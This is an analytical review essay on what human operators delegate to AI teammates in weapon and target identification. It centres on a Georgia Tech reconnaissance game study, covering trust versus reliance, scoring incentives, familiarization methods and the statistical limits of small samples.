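# What Human Operators Delegate to an AI Teammate in Weapons Identification, and How Experience Changes It

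## What it means to hand an identification task to a machine

Target identification means establishing whether an object or person is hostile, neutral or friendly. Weapon identification is narrower and means establishing whether a target carries a weapon, or which weapon it carries. Aircrews, infantry, drone operators and baggage screeners do one or both, usually with little time, and mistaking a threat for a harmless target, or the reverse, can kill someone. Machines have supported them for decades with radar, X-ray images and alarms. A machine can now also do some of the identification itself, or fly to where it has to happen, while the human attends to something else.

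The operator is the human who works with such a machine and can direct or overrule it. An agent, or AI teammate, is a machine that carries out part of the mission itself. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others are models that learned from data. A decision-support system only recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a human to approve. Some of the targeting software that armed forces now use works this way. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to select the 133 experiments it reviews. It includes studies in which people and fairly autonomous agents worked towards a shared goal, and excludes studies of people merely using an AI tool.

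The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that the word "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver and that "supertool" would be more honest. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* keeps the word, on the grounds that the human and the machine depend on each other's work, but rejects the idea that they hold equal authority. It notes that researchers in the field generally accept that the human should be in charge, because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and because they work better when they stay engaged.

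### The steps of identification

Suppose an aircraft crew, with an uncrewed aircraft under its command, is patrolling a coast when a small boat appears well outside the shipping lanes. The crew has to complete four steps before it can act sensibly, and a machine could do some or all of them.

| Step | What the crew needs to know | What a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Scan radar and video and mark the boat |
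| Target identification | Is it hostile, neutral or friendly? | Compare its course and shape with known traffic and propose a label |
| Weapon identification | Is it armed, and with what? | Fly close enough to film the deck, and perhaps label what the film shows |
| Decision | What should the crew do? | Rank the options: keep watching, warn the boat off, call a patrol ship |

The crew can divide this list almost anywhere. For instance, they might let the machine search and fly close but keep the labelling and the decision for themselves. The automation researcher Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a more general breakdown, which Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recount in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision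 and carrying out an action.

Weapon identification fits that scheme awkwardly because acquiring the information can itself be risky. Someone or something has to bring a camera within reach of the boat's guns, and then judge from the picture what is on the deck, which may be wrong. An operator who sends in the uncrewed aircraft and reads the video personally delegates the danger but keeps the judgement. If that arrangement fails, the crew loses an aircraft. An operator who flies in personally and lets software label the video does the reverse, and if the software fails, the crew may report a fishing rod as a rifle.

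Experiments differ in which parts of an identification task they give the machine. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes a reconnaissance game built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the game, either aircraft can identify a target from a safe distance but must enter a weapon's range to identify the weapon, so ordering an aircraft to identify weapons mainly means ordering it to take damage. Most other experiments put nobody in danger and test only whether people will accept a machine's assessment.

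### Delegation and advice-taking

Delegation means giving the machine a task before seeing what it will do or answer, whereas advice-taking means seeing its answer first and then accepting or rejecting it. An operator who sends the uncrewed aircraft to find out whether the boat is armed is delegating, and can rely only on a general opinion of the machine and the situation. An operator deciding whether to believe a label that reads "armed" is taking advice, and can at least compare the label with the picture.

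Few researchers have watched the same people make both choices. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did so in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents that outside entrants had built from large language models. The tournament involved no targets or weapons, but its design clearly separates the two choices.

On one type of question, any player, human or machine, could buzz in and answer at once. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could lose it points. The humans could not see an agent's answer before it buzzed. Their only control was to mute it on these questions for the rest of the game. One agent, given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it. On the other type of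 question, the humans gave an initial answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions about muting and 1,440 about the agents' advice.

The players took advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When they were wrong and an agent had the right answer, they failed to adopt it in 3.9% of cases, and they gave up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen. They were less skilled at delegating. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, but only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment. 73% came late, when the agent might already have lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

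This does not establish that people are better at using advice than at delegating. Gor and colleagues judged the timing of each muting against a policy with perfect knowledge of the questions and of the agents' behaviour, which no team could have matched. Muting also withdraws a delegation that is already running, whereas an operator who has to order an agent into action must start one. The evidence is firmer that delegating and taking advice are separate choices. A muted agent's suggestions still appeared on the advice questions, so a team could stop an agent from answering on its own and still use its suggestions.

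### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the machine will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "I trust the agent". Reliance is what the operator does with the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. They warn that a high trust rating does not show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

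A questionnaire about trust can miss changes in how people use an automated aid, so it is not a safe substitute for observing their behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether images made of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, contained more blue or more orange. Each person answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and answered again. For half of them the aid improved over six blocks from 50% correct to 100%; for the rest it deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and these ratings stayed flat in both groups. However, people with the improving aid tended to switch to its answer more often over time, and people with the deteriorating aid less often. The effect was modest, as the two trends differed clearly from each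 other but neither was significant alone.

Trust and delegation also diverge when measured at the same moment. Chiatti and colleagues showed 56 engineering students an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. In 172 of the 217 cases with a rating of 3 or 4 (79.3%), they still chose to keep control. They combined low trust with full delegation only three times. In that setting, trust seems nearly necessary for delegation but far from sufficient. However, the students were only stating an intention, and their choices had no consequences.

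Trust still matters. In the same data, students were much more willing to delegate on videos where their trust was higher than usual, and students who gave higher trust ratings overall were also more willing. Similarly, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people with a stronger belief in the AI's accuracy delegated more decisions, as did people with more general trust in automation. But people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed published correlations between trust and dependence across people and found that they were quite low on average.

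An operator's rating of a machine's competence is not enough to predict what they will delegate to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises earlier findings that willingness to delegate varies with the task, its perceived risks and the control that people retain, and that people may be especially reluctant to hand over morally weighty decisions. With weapons, the danger to a crew can make operators more willing to delegate. An operator may consider an uncrewed aircraft a mediocre spotter and still send it towards the guns, because they would rather lose the aircraft than a crew.

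### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine when it is wrong. For example, a crew member looks at a boat and correctly sees a fishing rod, but the software labels it a rifle, so the crew member changes the report to "armed".

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or preferring a human source of equal quality. For example, the software correctly labels an object as a rifle, but a crew member dismisses the label as a computer's guess, even though they accepted the same call from a colleague earlier.

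Both terms describe errors that an observer can count, but the count alone does not establish the motive. Gor and colleagues found 31 cases in which the humans' wrong first answer matched one agent's answer while the other agent was right. The teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. They rejected correct machine advice, but hardly out of dislike for machines, since they were holding on to their own opinion after the other agent had confirmed it.

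### How researchers measure delegation

Bowers and colleagues used several signs of delegation that a computer can log. The most direct is the commands an operator gives, such as an order to search for weapons. Commands show what an operator intends, but their absence could mean either complete delegation or neglect. Some participants sent no commands in four rounds, while the agent went on choosing its own work in its automatic setting.

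Another measure is the share of identifications that each side makes. If a team identifies ten weapons and the agent accounts for seven, the agent's share is 70%. This shows who did the work, but it also depends on how fast each aircraft moves and where the targets are. Researchers can also record the time the agent spends in each control setting. In the Georgia Tech game, the agent could choose its own priorities, follow priorities that the human set, or go exactly where the human sent it. Time in these settings indicates how closely the operator controlled the agent, but not which job the operator handed over, because a person can set priorities either to send the agent after weapons or to keep it away from them. The measures are most informative together. All of them cover the whole mission, whereas Bowers and colleagues gave participants their trust questionnaire only once, after the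 last round.

The standard measure for advice is the proportion of answers switched. Holland and colleagues calculated it as the number of times a person changed an answer to match the aid's, divided by the number of times the person's first answer differed from the aid's. If a screener judges 50 bags, disagrees with the software on 20 of them and then switches on five, the switching rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. A cruder measure, the share of final answers that agree with the machine, would be 35 out of 50, or 70%, because it includes the 30 bags on which the two agreed from the start.

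Neither figure measures whether people were right to switch. To judge that, a researcher has to know the right answer and sort the cases by whether the person or the machine had it. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a human answer before showing the machine's. When people truly delegate a task, they give no first answer, so to judge the decision, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it, as Gor and colleagues did for every muting.

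That difficulty may help explain why so much more is known about advice than about delegation. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, examined 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2013 and June 2023, and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67 of them, people saw the AI's answer together with the problem, and in 28 they saw it after giving their own answer. Only nine allowed delegation, and in some of those the machine assigned work to the human. The review left out robotics and gaming studies, so it does not fully cover military simulations. But few experiments measure actual delegation of weapon identification. Most of the evidence concerns people who have already seen a machine's answer, and it bears far more on whether they will believe a label than on whether they will send a machine into range to get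 one.

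## A reconnaissance game in which identifying weapons is dangerous

Bowers and colleagues at Georgia Tech built a game, described in May 2025, in which an operator can order a machine into range of a weapon to identify it. Few other experiments allow this. The game simulates intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means searching an area and reporting what is there. Two aircraft search a flat map. The participant flies the dark blue one by clicking where it should go, and the agent flies the teal one. Yellow dots mark unidentified targets. Once identified, a dot turns purple if the target is neutral or red if it is hostile. Hostile targets carry weapons, and a ring around the dot shows each weapon's range.

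The team has four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as it can. Each aircraft starts with 10 health points and takes damage if it flies inside a weapon's range. An aircraft with no health points left is lost.

The game grew out of an earlier flight simulator with only one aircraft, which an automated pilot flew while the human rode along as an analyst. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, used it to study how people search for enemy ships hidden among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego. They report in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* that a pilot of the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft helped develop the scenarios. In that simulator, the human shared every danger the aircraft flew into. The 2025 game added a second, uncrewed aircraft that can be sent into danger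 while the human stays away.

### Why weapon identification draws fire

Each aircraft carries a long-range sensor that identifies targets and a short-range sensor that identifies weapons. In the earlier simulator, these were two cameras. The long-range camera showed a ship's class, and a sharper, shorter-range camera showed what threat the ship posed. Each camera worked only when the ship was within its range.

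Bowers and colleagues set the distances so that the weapons reach further than the short-range sensor but not as far as the long-range one. To use invented numbers, the long-range sensor might work at 10 kilometres, a ship's weapon at 6 and the short-range sensor at 3. An aircraft that stops 8 kilometres away can identify the ship as hostile without taking damage. To identify the ship's weapon, it must fly 5 kilometres closer, the last 3 under fire, and then get out again. An aircraft can also enter weapon range by accident on its way somewhere else, but only weapon identification requires it to.

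The agent's aircraft withstands this fire better than the human's. Bowers and colleagues made them different because a real uncrewed aircraft would probably be built differently from a crewed one, and would typically be smaller. They also thought the difference was useful for the experiment because operators could exploit it by sending in the agent, which the same weapon would harm less. They do not say how much tougher the agent's aircraft is, but both aircraft start with 10 health points, so the agent's presumably loses them more slowly.

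Pilots have worked with uncrewed aircraft in a similar arrangement. Hodges reports in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries in a US Air Force training event in Florida. This type of aircraft can operate semi-autonomously in "high-risk environments".

### How the agent chooses where to fly

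The agent follows rules that the researchers wrote and is not a trained model. Its main rule is to fly to the nearest valid target. Two settings determine which targets are valid. The search type is either "targets only" or "targets and weapons", and the search area is either the whole map or one quarter of it.

The agent has no setting for weapons alone, so when an operator orders it to look for weapons, it also flies to unidentified targets whenever they are nearer. This rule is easy to predict but short-sighted. If one target is just ahead and eight more are clustered in a far corner, the agent goes to the single one first.

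The operator can control the agent in three modes and switch between them at any time by pressing a button or clicking on the map.

In **Auto**, the agent chooses both settings itself, using two rules of thumb that it reapplies periodically. The first, Risk Level, sets the search type from the agent's remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby. Presumably a damaged agent among many hostile targets stops looking for weapons, but Bowers and colleagues do not print the formula. The second, Density Ratio, sets the search area by sending the agent to the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, provided that quarter has at least seven more than any other. If the four quarters hold 16, 8, 7 and 5 unknown targets, the lead is eight and the agent gives priority to the first. If the first quarter held only 14, the lead would be six and the rule would not apply.

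In this mode the operator no longer decides where the agent should search or whether it should risk its aircraft. Neither rule, as Bowers and colleagues describe it, accounts for the time remaining or the human's health. A damaged agent might therefore stop identifying weapons in the last half-minute, even when the team needs only two more to finish and has good reason to take the risk.

**Priorities.** The operator chooses the search type and area, for example "targets and weapons, north-east", and the agent works out which target to visit next and how to get there. By choosing the search type, the operator also decides how much danger the agent should face. The operator must also keep watching the agent, because Risk Level sets the search type only in Auto. Nothing in the published description suggests that an agent told to find weapons will stop searching when its health runs low.

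Under **Override**, the operator sends the agent to a particular point or tells it to hold its position, which switches off the agent's own route planning. The operator delegates only the steering between points, and must divide attention and clicks between two aircraft.

An operator can delegate dangerous work in any of these modes. Someone who places a waypoint inside a weapon's ring controls nearly every move the agent makes but still sends it to take the damage. Leaving the agent in Auto gives up much more control, yet the agent may avoid weapons altogether.

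### What the points reward

The team earns or loses points as follows. The last column converts each amount into weapon identifications, the least valuable item.

| Event | Points | Worth in weapon identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a target | +10 | 2 |
| Identifying a weapon | +5 | 1 |
| Each health point the human has left at the end | +70 | 14 |
| Each second left at the end | +15 | 3 |
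| Losing the human's aircraft | −400 | 80 |
| Losing the agent's aircraft | −300 | 60 |

Identifying weapons earns few points for the risk involved. If the human flies into range, identifies one weapon and loses one health point, the team gains 5 points for the weapon and loses 70 for the health point. To make up for that lost health point, the team would need to identify 14 weapons or finish the round about 4.7 seconds sooner. Identifying a target from a safe distance earns twice as many points as identifying a weapon, with no loss of health.

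Damage to the agent doesn't affect the score unless its aircraft is lost, because the health bonus depends on the human's remaining health. Losing the agent's aircraft takes 300 points from the team, while losing five human health points takes 350. Towards the end of a round, when the agent has little work left to do, an operator who cared only about the score would therefore rather sacrifice the agent's aircraft than take five points of damage. Losing the human's aircraft carries a 400-point penalty and also forfeits the health bonus, which is worth 700 points at full health.

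For a round that both aircraft survive, the score is

score = identification points + 70 × *h* + 15 × *t*

where *h* is the human's remaining health and *t* is the number of seconds left when the team finishes.

An operator can play safely by identifying targets from a distance and leaving all the weapons to the agent. The operator's health then stays at 10, which is worth 700 points. Bowers and colleagues put the identification points at 600, for a total of about 1,300. The operator gets no time bonus, because a round ends early only when the team has identified every target and weapon, and the agent cannot identify all the weapons alone in four minutes.

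To earn the bonus, the human has to identify some weapons too. The fastest finish that Bowers and colleagues observed left 84 seconds on the clock and earned a bonus of 1,260 points, almost as much as the entire safe score. Even if the human had ended such a round with a single health point, the team would have scored about 1,930.

The benefit of finishing that fast is clear, but closer cases are hard to judge during a round. Suppose a minute remains, the team has identified every target, eight weapons are left, and either aircraft needs ten seconds per weapon. (These figures are invented, because Bowers and colleagues do not report how long an identification takes.) Working alone, the agent identifies six of the eight before time runs out, and the team gets no bonus. If the operator identifies four while the agent identifies the other four, the team finishes with 20 seconds left and gains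 300 points for time and 10 for the two extra weapons.

Whether that raises the team's score depends on the damage. If each weapon does one health point of damage, the operator loses 280 points and the team comes out 30 ahead. If each does two, the operator loses 560 and the team ends up 250 behind. If the team runs out of time with one weapon left, the operator still loses the points for damage and gets no bonus. Trying for the time bonus is therefore a gamble for anyone not confident of finishing, and many participants who tried for it lost more from damage than they gained.

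The participants' pay may have made the gamble more attractive, because the top 20% received a 25% bonus. A bonus based on rank gives people a reason to take risks even when the average result is no better, since a safe 1,300 adds little to the pay of someone who expects a fifth of the others to beat it.

### Gaps in the published scoring

The 600 identification points in the safe score are hard to explain. Bowers and colleagues describe them as the reward for identifying all targets, which at 10 points each would mean 60 targets, but they do not report how many targets were on the maps. In the notes to the game's public code, gt-cec's *MAISR*, the developers call 30 "a good setting", but 30 targets would yield at most 450 points, even if every target were hostile and the team identified every weapon. If the 600 points include weapons, and each hostile target had one weapon, there must have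 been between 40 and 60 targets. For example, 50 targets with 20 weapons between them would give 600 points. If the 600 points do not include weapons, a cautious team would score somewhat more than 1,300, because the agent would add 5 points for each weapon it identified. Neither reading changes how many points a unit of health or a second is worth.

More seriously, the paper does not state how quickly an aircraft loses health inside a weapon's range. Without knowing that rate or how much tougher the agent's aircraft is, readers cannot work out from the published rules how many weapons the human should identify. Bowers and colleagues say that the game has no obvious best strategy, and participants had to judge the trade-off by playing. It is also unclear whether a round continues after one aircraft is lost.

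### Delegating danger without delegating judgement

The rules that Bowers and colleagues describe give the agent no way to misidentify a target. When any aircraft brings a target within range of the right sensor, the map correctly shows what the target is. An operator who sends the agent to identify a weapon may wonder whether it will arrive in time or survive the trip, but has no reason to doubt the identification.

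A crew that sends an uncrewed aircraft towards a suspicious boat usually still has to interpret the video. The game has no video, so the operator has no such judgement to make or delegate. The remaining judgements are where each aircraft should go and how much damage it should risk.

Automation bias about who is armed therefore cannot occur in this game, because the agent never gives the operator a wrong answer to follow. Operators can still rely on the agent too much, for instance by leaving it within a weapon's range until its aircraft is lost, or use it too little. Someone who keeps it away from weapons is probably worried about losing it or has not noticed how tough it is, but has no reason to worry that it will mistake one weapon for another. The trust questionnaire asked about the agent's competence and reliability in the mission, which here means flying to useful places and surviving,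 so a high rating is no evidence that a participant would trust software to tell an armed person from an unarmed one.

The game's rules also favor risking the agent's aircraft. It is the tougher aircraft, its loss carries a smaller penalty, and damage short of loss carries none. An operator who sends the agent after weapons may feel that machines ought to take the risks, or may be responding to the scoring. The game can't be used to distinguish these motives, because nobody is in real danger and both lead to the same order.

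The operator would have to use judgement again if the game were changed slightly so that the agent's short-range sensor was wrong one time in ten. They would have to decide whether to accept each label or fly into range to check it, and every check would give up some of the safety gained by sending the agent.

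## What operators handed over, and how it changed over four rounds

Bowers and colleagues tested their game with 60 people at a university, aged 18 to 39, nearly all of whom played video games. They split the participants into three groups of 20 to compare methods of familiarization, or teaching an operator about a machine teammate before the mission. One group read a six-page description of the agent, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to explain how an AI model works and where it fails. Another group practised with the agent for one round. The control group did neither. Everyone then played four main rounds, and the researchers also quizzed them about the agent and interviewed them.

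### How closely people controlled the agent

All three groups spent more than 70% of their time in Priorities mode, where the operator sets what the agent searches for and where. Most operators therefore handed over the flying but still decided whether the agent should go near weapons.

For the rest of the time, the readers steered the agent point by point in Override more than the other groups did (p = 0.031) and made less use of Auto, in which the agent chooses its own work (p = 0.025). The practice group was the most willing to use Auto, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if familiarization had no effect. Bowers and colleagues counted results below 0.05 as significant.

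The interviews suggest why. Eight people in the practice group said Auto worked well, compared with two in the other groups. Six people who had not practised said they had hesitated to use it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the rounds counted. Reading about the agent seems to have done little to remove that worry. Most participants considered the two formulas behind Auto too complex to be useful during play, but many formed an opinion of the agent after watching it fly around for a few minutes.

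Individuals varied much more than these group averages suggest. Some participants never sent the agent a command. Seven sent it so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. Bowers and colleagues suggest testing whether certain personality traits lead to this micromanagement, and whether people who choose high-stakes careers tend to have those traits.

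Across all 60 participants, however, the level of control had no significant effect on the score. This is consistent with the seven doing badly, since they were too few to change the overall result much.

Most people divided the work by area, sending the agent to one half of the map and searching the other half themselves. A smaller number kept the two aircraft close together for most of the round, which tended to produce low scores. Splitting the map didn't guarantee a high score either, as both the best and the worst players did it. It also leaves open which aircraft will take the risk of approaching hostile targets, since each half contains some.

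### Who went after the weapons

Both familiarized groups were more willing than the control group to send the agent into danger. They ordered it to identify weapons more often (p = 0.021) and targets less often (p = 0.0007). These findings overlap because the search setting has only two positions, so an operator who chooses one more often will usually choose the other less. The result for targets is the most statistically secure in the experiment.

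Whether the agent ended up doing more of the dangerous work is less certain. The agent made a larger share of the weapon identifications in the readers' group than in the others, but the difference over the four rounds was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Bowers and colleagues report clearer differences in the first two rounds (p = 0.0199), but it is unclear from their wording whether this figure refers to the agent's share or to the orders.

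The agent's share of the weapons identified may not reflect the orders it was given. Suppose two operators each play a round with 20 weapons. The first orders the agent to look for weapons throughout, but also joins in to win the time bonus, and each aircraft identifies ten. The agent's share is 50%. The second operator never gives the order, stays away from every weapon and leaves the agent in Auto, where it happens to identify six. The agent's share is 100%, although this operator never asked it to take any risk and the team identified far fewer weapons.

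The share therefore also depends heavily on how willing the human was to take risks. It is even harder to interpret because the agent can go after weapons without an order in Auto, which the practice group used the most.

The readers tended to take this division of labour furthest. They concentrated on identifying targets and left the weapons entirely to the agent, so the agent bore all the mission's risk. The agent has no setting for weapons alone, so an operator who wants it to spend its time on them has to identify the targets in an area first, leaving only the weapons for it to find.

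### The change from round to round

Nobody had told the control group about the agent's strengths, but in the later rounds this group also began sending the agent after weapons. The three groups differed most in rounds 1 and 2, and played similarly by rounds 3 and 4. Bowers and colleagues conclude that people would have discovered this strategy anyway, and that familiarization helped them discover it sooner.

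The control group could have found it by watching the game's displays. The notes to the game's code by gt-cec list windows for the score and for health, so a player could notice that the agent lost less health under fire and that its injuries carried no penalty for the team.

In later rounds, the familiarized groups also used Auto less, and Priorities and Override more. The change was clearest in the practice group, where it just reached the threshold for significance (p = 0.05), while the control group showed no change. So the people who had used Auto most at the start took back some control from the agent. Perhaps they had seen enough of the agent's choices to think they could do better, or perhaps they had more attention to spare once they knew the game.

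The control group handed over more of the dangerous work without changing how closely it directed the agent. The practice group at first let the agent make more of its own decisions, but later made more of them itself. An operator can give the agent riskier jobs while supervising it more closely, so it is misleading to say that people "delegated more" with experience.

Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the document, which seems to conflict with the finding that the readers adopted the common strategy fastest. One explanation is that some of the information was much easier to use than the rest. A person who reads that the agent's aircraft is tougher can act on that in the first minute, but needs longer to connect a description of how the agent selects targets with what a teal aircraft is doing on the screen.

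### Similar scores and a safe strategy

Familiarization did not raise the average score significantly.

| Group | Average round score | Standard deviation | Average quiz score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores were spread around the average. The readers' scores varied the least, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.184).

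Bowers and colleagues attribute the bunching to the readers' choice of strategy. Most of the people who left every weapon to the agent, and so settled for the safe score of about 1,300, were readers. In the other groups, more people flew into weapon range themselves. The best of them earned both the health bonus and the time bonus, but many did not benefit from the risk.

Bowers and colleagues call this an "over-fixation" on the safe strategy and blame the document for biasing its readers against risk. That may be too harsh, because all three group averages are within 25 points of the 1,300 that a safe player could expect. Taking more risks made both very high and very low scores more likely, but added few or no points on average. The extra pay for top scorers rewarded gambling, but a commander with a real crew would probably prefer the safe strategy's narrower spread of results.

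The round-by-round scores also don't fit the idea that readers were simply stuck. Scores fell between rounds 2 and 3, but the readers' scores fell the least, and in round 4 the readers had the highest average of any group. If the document held them back, the effect didn't show in their average by the end. They missed the very top of the score range, but some of them might have started to try for the time bonus in a fifth or sixth round.

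The practice group reported significantly more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the other groups, although overall workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.12) and the groups were about equally aware of what was happening in the game. Across participants, frustration was associated with taking damage, identifying more weapons than the agent did, and finishing a round early. Finishing early earned the largest bonuses, but people who did so had to fly into range of weapons themselves while keeping an eye on a second aircraft. Leaving the dangerous work to the agent was probably less tiring as well as safer, which may be part of why people settled on it.

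### What people learned by reading and by practising

In the interviews, 23 participants said it was valuable to know how the agent makes decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses compared with the human. Knowing how the agent decides helps an operator predict where it will go next, while knowing its strengths helps the operator choose which jobs to give it. For weapon identification, the most important fact was that the agent's aircraft could take more damage.

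The two familiarized groups talked about the agent differently. Eight readers repeatedly explained its actions by its internal rules, as did four people in the other groups. Fifteen people in the practice group described it mainly by what they had seen it do, compared with 11 in the control group and eight readers. Four people in the control group treated it as a black box, as did one person in each of the other groups.

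Both familiarized groups did slightly better than the control group on the three-question quiz, but not significantly so (p = 0.37). Practice was a good way to learn how the agent plans its path. About 90% of the practice group answered that question correctly, compared with 80% of the readers and 75% of the control group. Fewer than half of the practice group answered each of the other two questions correctly, and they typically failed to understand how the agent selects its targets. The readers scored only 60% and 45% on these two questions, even though they had been given six pages on the subject.

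The evidence is mixed on whether people work better with an agent when they understand it better. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied teams in which members could ask each other to take over a task. When the agents explained why they made or answered such a request, the human participants formed a more accurate picture of their teammates, but the teams did not perform better.

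In an earlier trial with teams made up only of agents, Schadd and colleagues did find that passing tasks around helped, provided the agents had accurate information about each other's skills. A programmed agent applies that information every time it decides whether to hand over a task, but a person may know that a teammate is better at something and still not think to ask, particularly when busy. Similarly, a participant in the Georgia Tech game could correctly answer a question about the agent's path planning without having any better idea of how to use that knowledge.

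People may also not use practice time to learn about the agent at all. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) gave eight volunteers a virtual-reality game about building railway lines, with an agent that carried out spoken requests. Four practised as they liked. An experimenter beside the other four told them to ask the agent for particular jobs, and later had them do something through the agent every 30 seconds.

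In the test sessions that followed, all four people from the guided group used the agent, making about one request for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four who had practised freely used it. Wu and colleagues then repeated the guided training with five new volunteers, and all of them used the agent too. Guided practice did not improve performance, but there were too few people to expect a clear answer on that.

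A later study, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found more encouraging results. It again compared guided with self-paced practice, this time on an unfamiliar logistics task. Guided participants worked with the agent much more robustly and tended to score higher. The timing of their requests also mattered, because the agent's help made the most difference when the stakes were highest.

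These agents wait for a spoken request and do nothing if the human forgets about them, so a trainer first has to teach the habit of asking. The Georgia Tech agent in the reconnaissance game starts work by itself, so its operators needed less encouragement to use it but had more to learn about when to interfere.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training with the agent and free experimentation. The advice is sensible because the readers and the practice group were strong in different areas. But each group received at most one kind of familiarization, so the experiment doesn't show that the combination works better than its parts. Combining them might even preserve the readers' caution, if they start practice having already decided that the weapons are the agent's job.

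### Small groups and mixed causes

Twenty people per group is a small sample. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, takes 0.4 standard deviations as a good first estimate of the smallest difference psychologists should care about. Comparing two groups of 20 gives slightly less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of that size. Brysbaert recommends 100, 200 or even more participants for experiments that compare separate groups.

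On the game's scores, 0.4 standard deviations is roughly 100 points, or what a team earns by finishing six or seven seconds sooner. Familiarization could well have raised scores by that much without Bowers and colleagues detecting it. Their results rule out a very large effect on scores but give no reason to think it is zero. The same applies to the quiz and to the agent's share of weapon identifications.

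Playing four rounds instead of one makes each person's average steadier. The public version of the game also saves its state every five seconds, according to gt-cec, or 48 times in a four-minute round. But those 48 records all come from the same person, so saving more often doesn't correct for chance differences between groups. A group of 20 that happens to include a few more cautious people than the other groups will still look more cautious.

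Brysbaert explains that small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an unusually large difference will reach significance. An effect that only just reaches p = 0.05 has about a 50% chance of reaching it again in an exact repeat of the study. The weapon-order result, at p = 0.021, should have a somewhat better chance, but it could still easily fail to replicate.

Bowers and colleagues report at least 15 p-values and applied the 0.05 threshold to each. If familiarization and experience made no difference, chance would produce fewer than one p-value below 0.05 on average, but eight of the 15 were below it. The tests overlap, which weakens this evidence, but it is still unlikely that the groups were all the same.

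It is harder to say which differences are real. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.003. The only result that meets that threshold is that the familiarized groups gave fewer orders to identify targets alone. I would not dismiss the other seven, because the correction is strict and several of them fit together, but I would treat them as good leads rather than settled facts.

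Brysbaert describes how the methodologist Scott Maxwell simulated experiments with groups of ten in which three medium-sized effects were all real. At least one effect was significant 71% of the time, but all three were significant only 4% of the time, and chance determined which ones. So when the orders differ significantly in the Georgia Tech data and the agent's share does not, this may reflect a real gap between what people ordered and what happened, or it may just be noise.

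The claim that the groups converged has the same kind of weakness. Bowers and colleagues compared the groups with each other, and earlier with later rounds within a group, but neither comparison directly tests whether the gap between the groups shrank. A difference can be significant in the first two rounds and not in the last two even if it has hardly changed. Convergence is the most likely reading because the control group drifted towards ordering weapon identification, but a direct test would need more people than the experiment had.

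Participants were also learning the game at the same time as they were learning about the agent, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Over four rounds, they found out how quickly health drains, how many points a weapon is worth and how long it takes to cross the map. Knowing these things could lead them to send the agent after weapons even if their opinion of it never changed.

Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, encountered this difficulty in an experiment for the US Army. In it, 66 people supervised two robot vehicles that asked for help at serious obstacles and marked possible targets, sometimes wrongly. After a first trial, an experimenter reviewed each person's performance with them through conversation alone, with a screen recording, or with a replay that highlighted hazards and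 showed when each vehicle was driving itself. Everyone then did a second trial.

Average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 on a combined measure, but the three kinds of review did not differ significantly. A conversation seemed to work about as well as the purpose-built software. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure any of the reviews helped, because no group went from the first trial to the second without a review. People may have improved because they had already used the simulation once.

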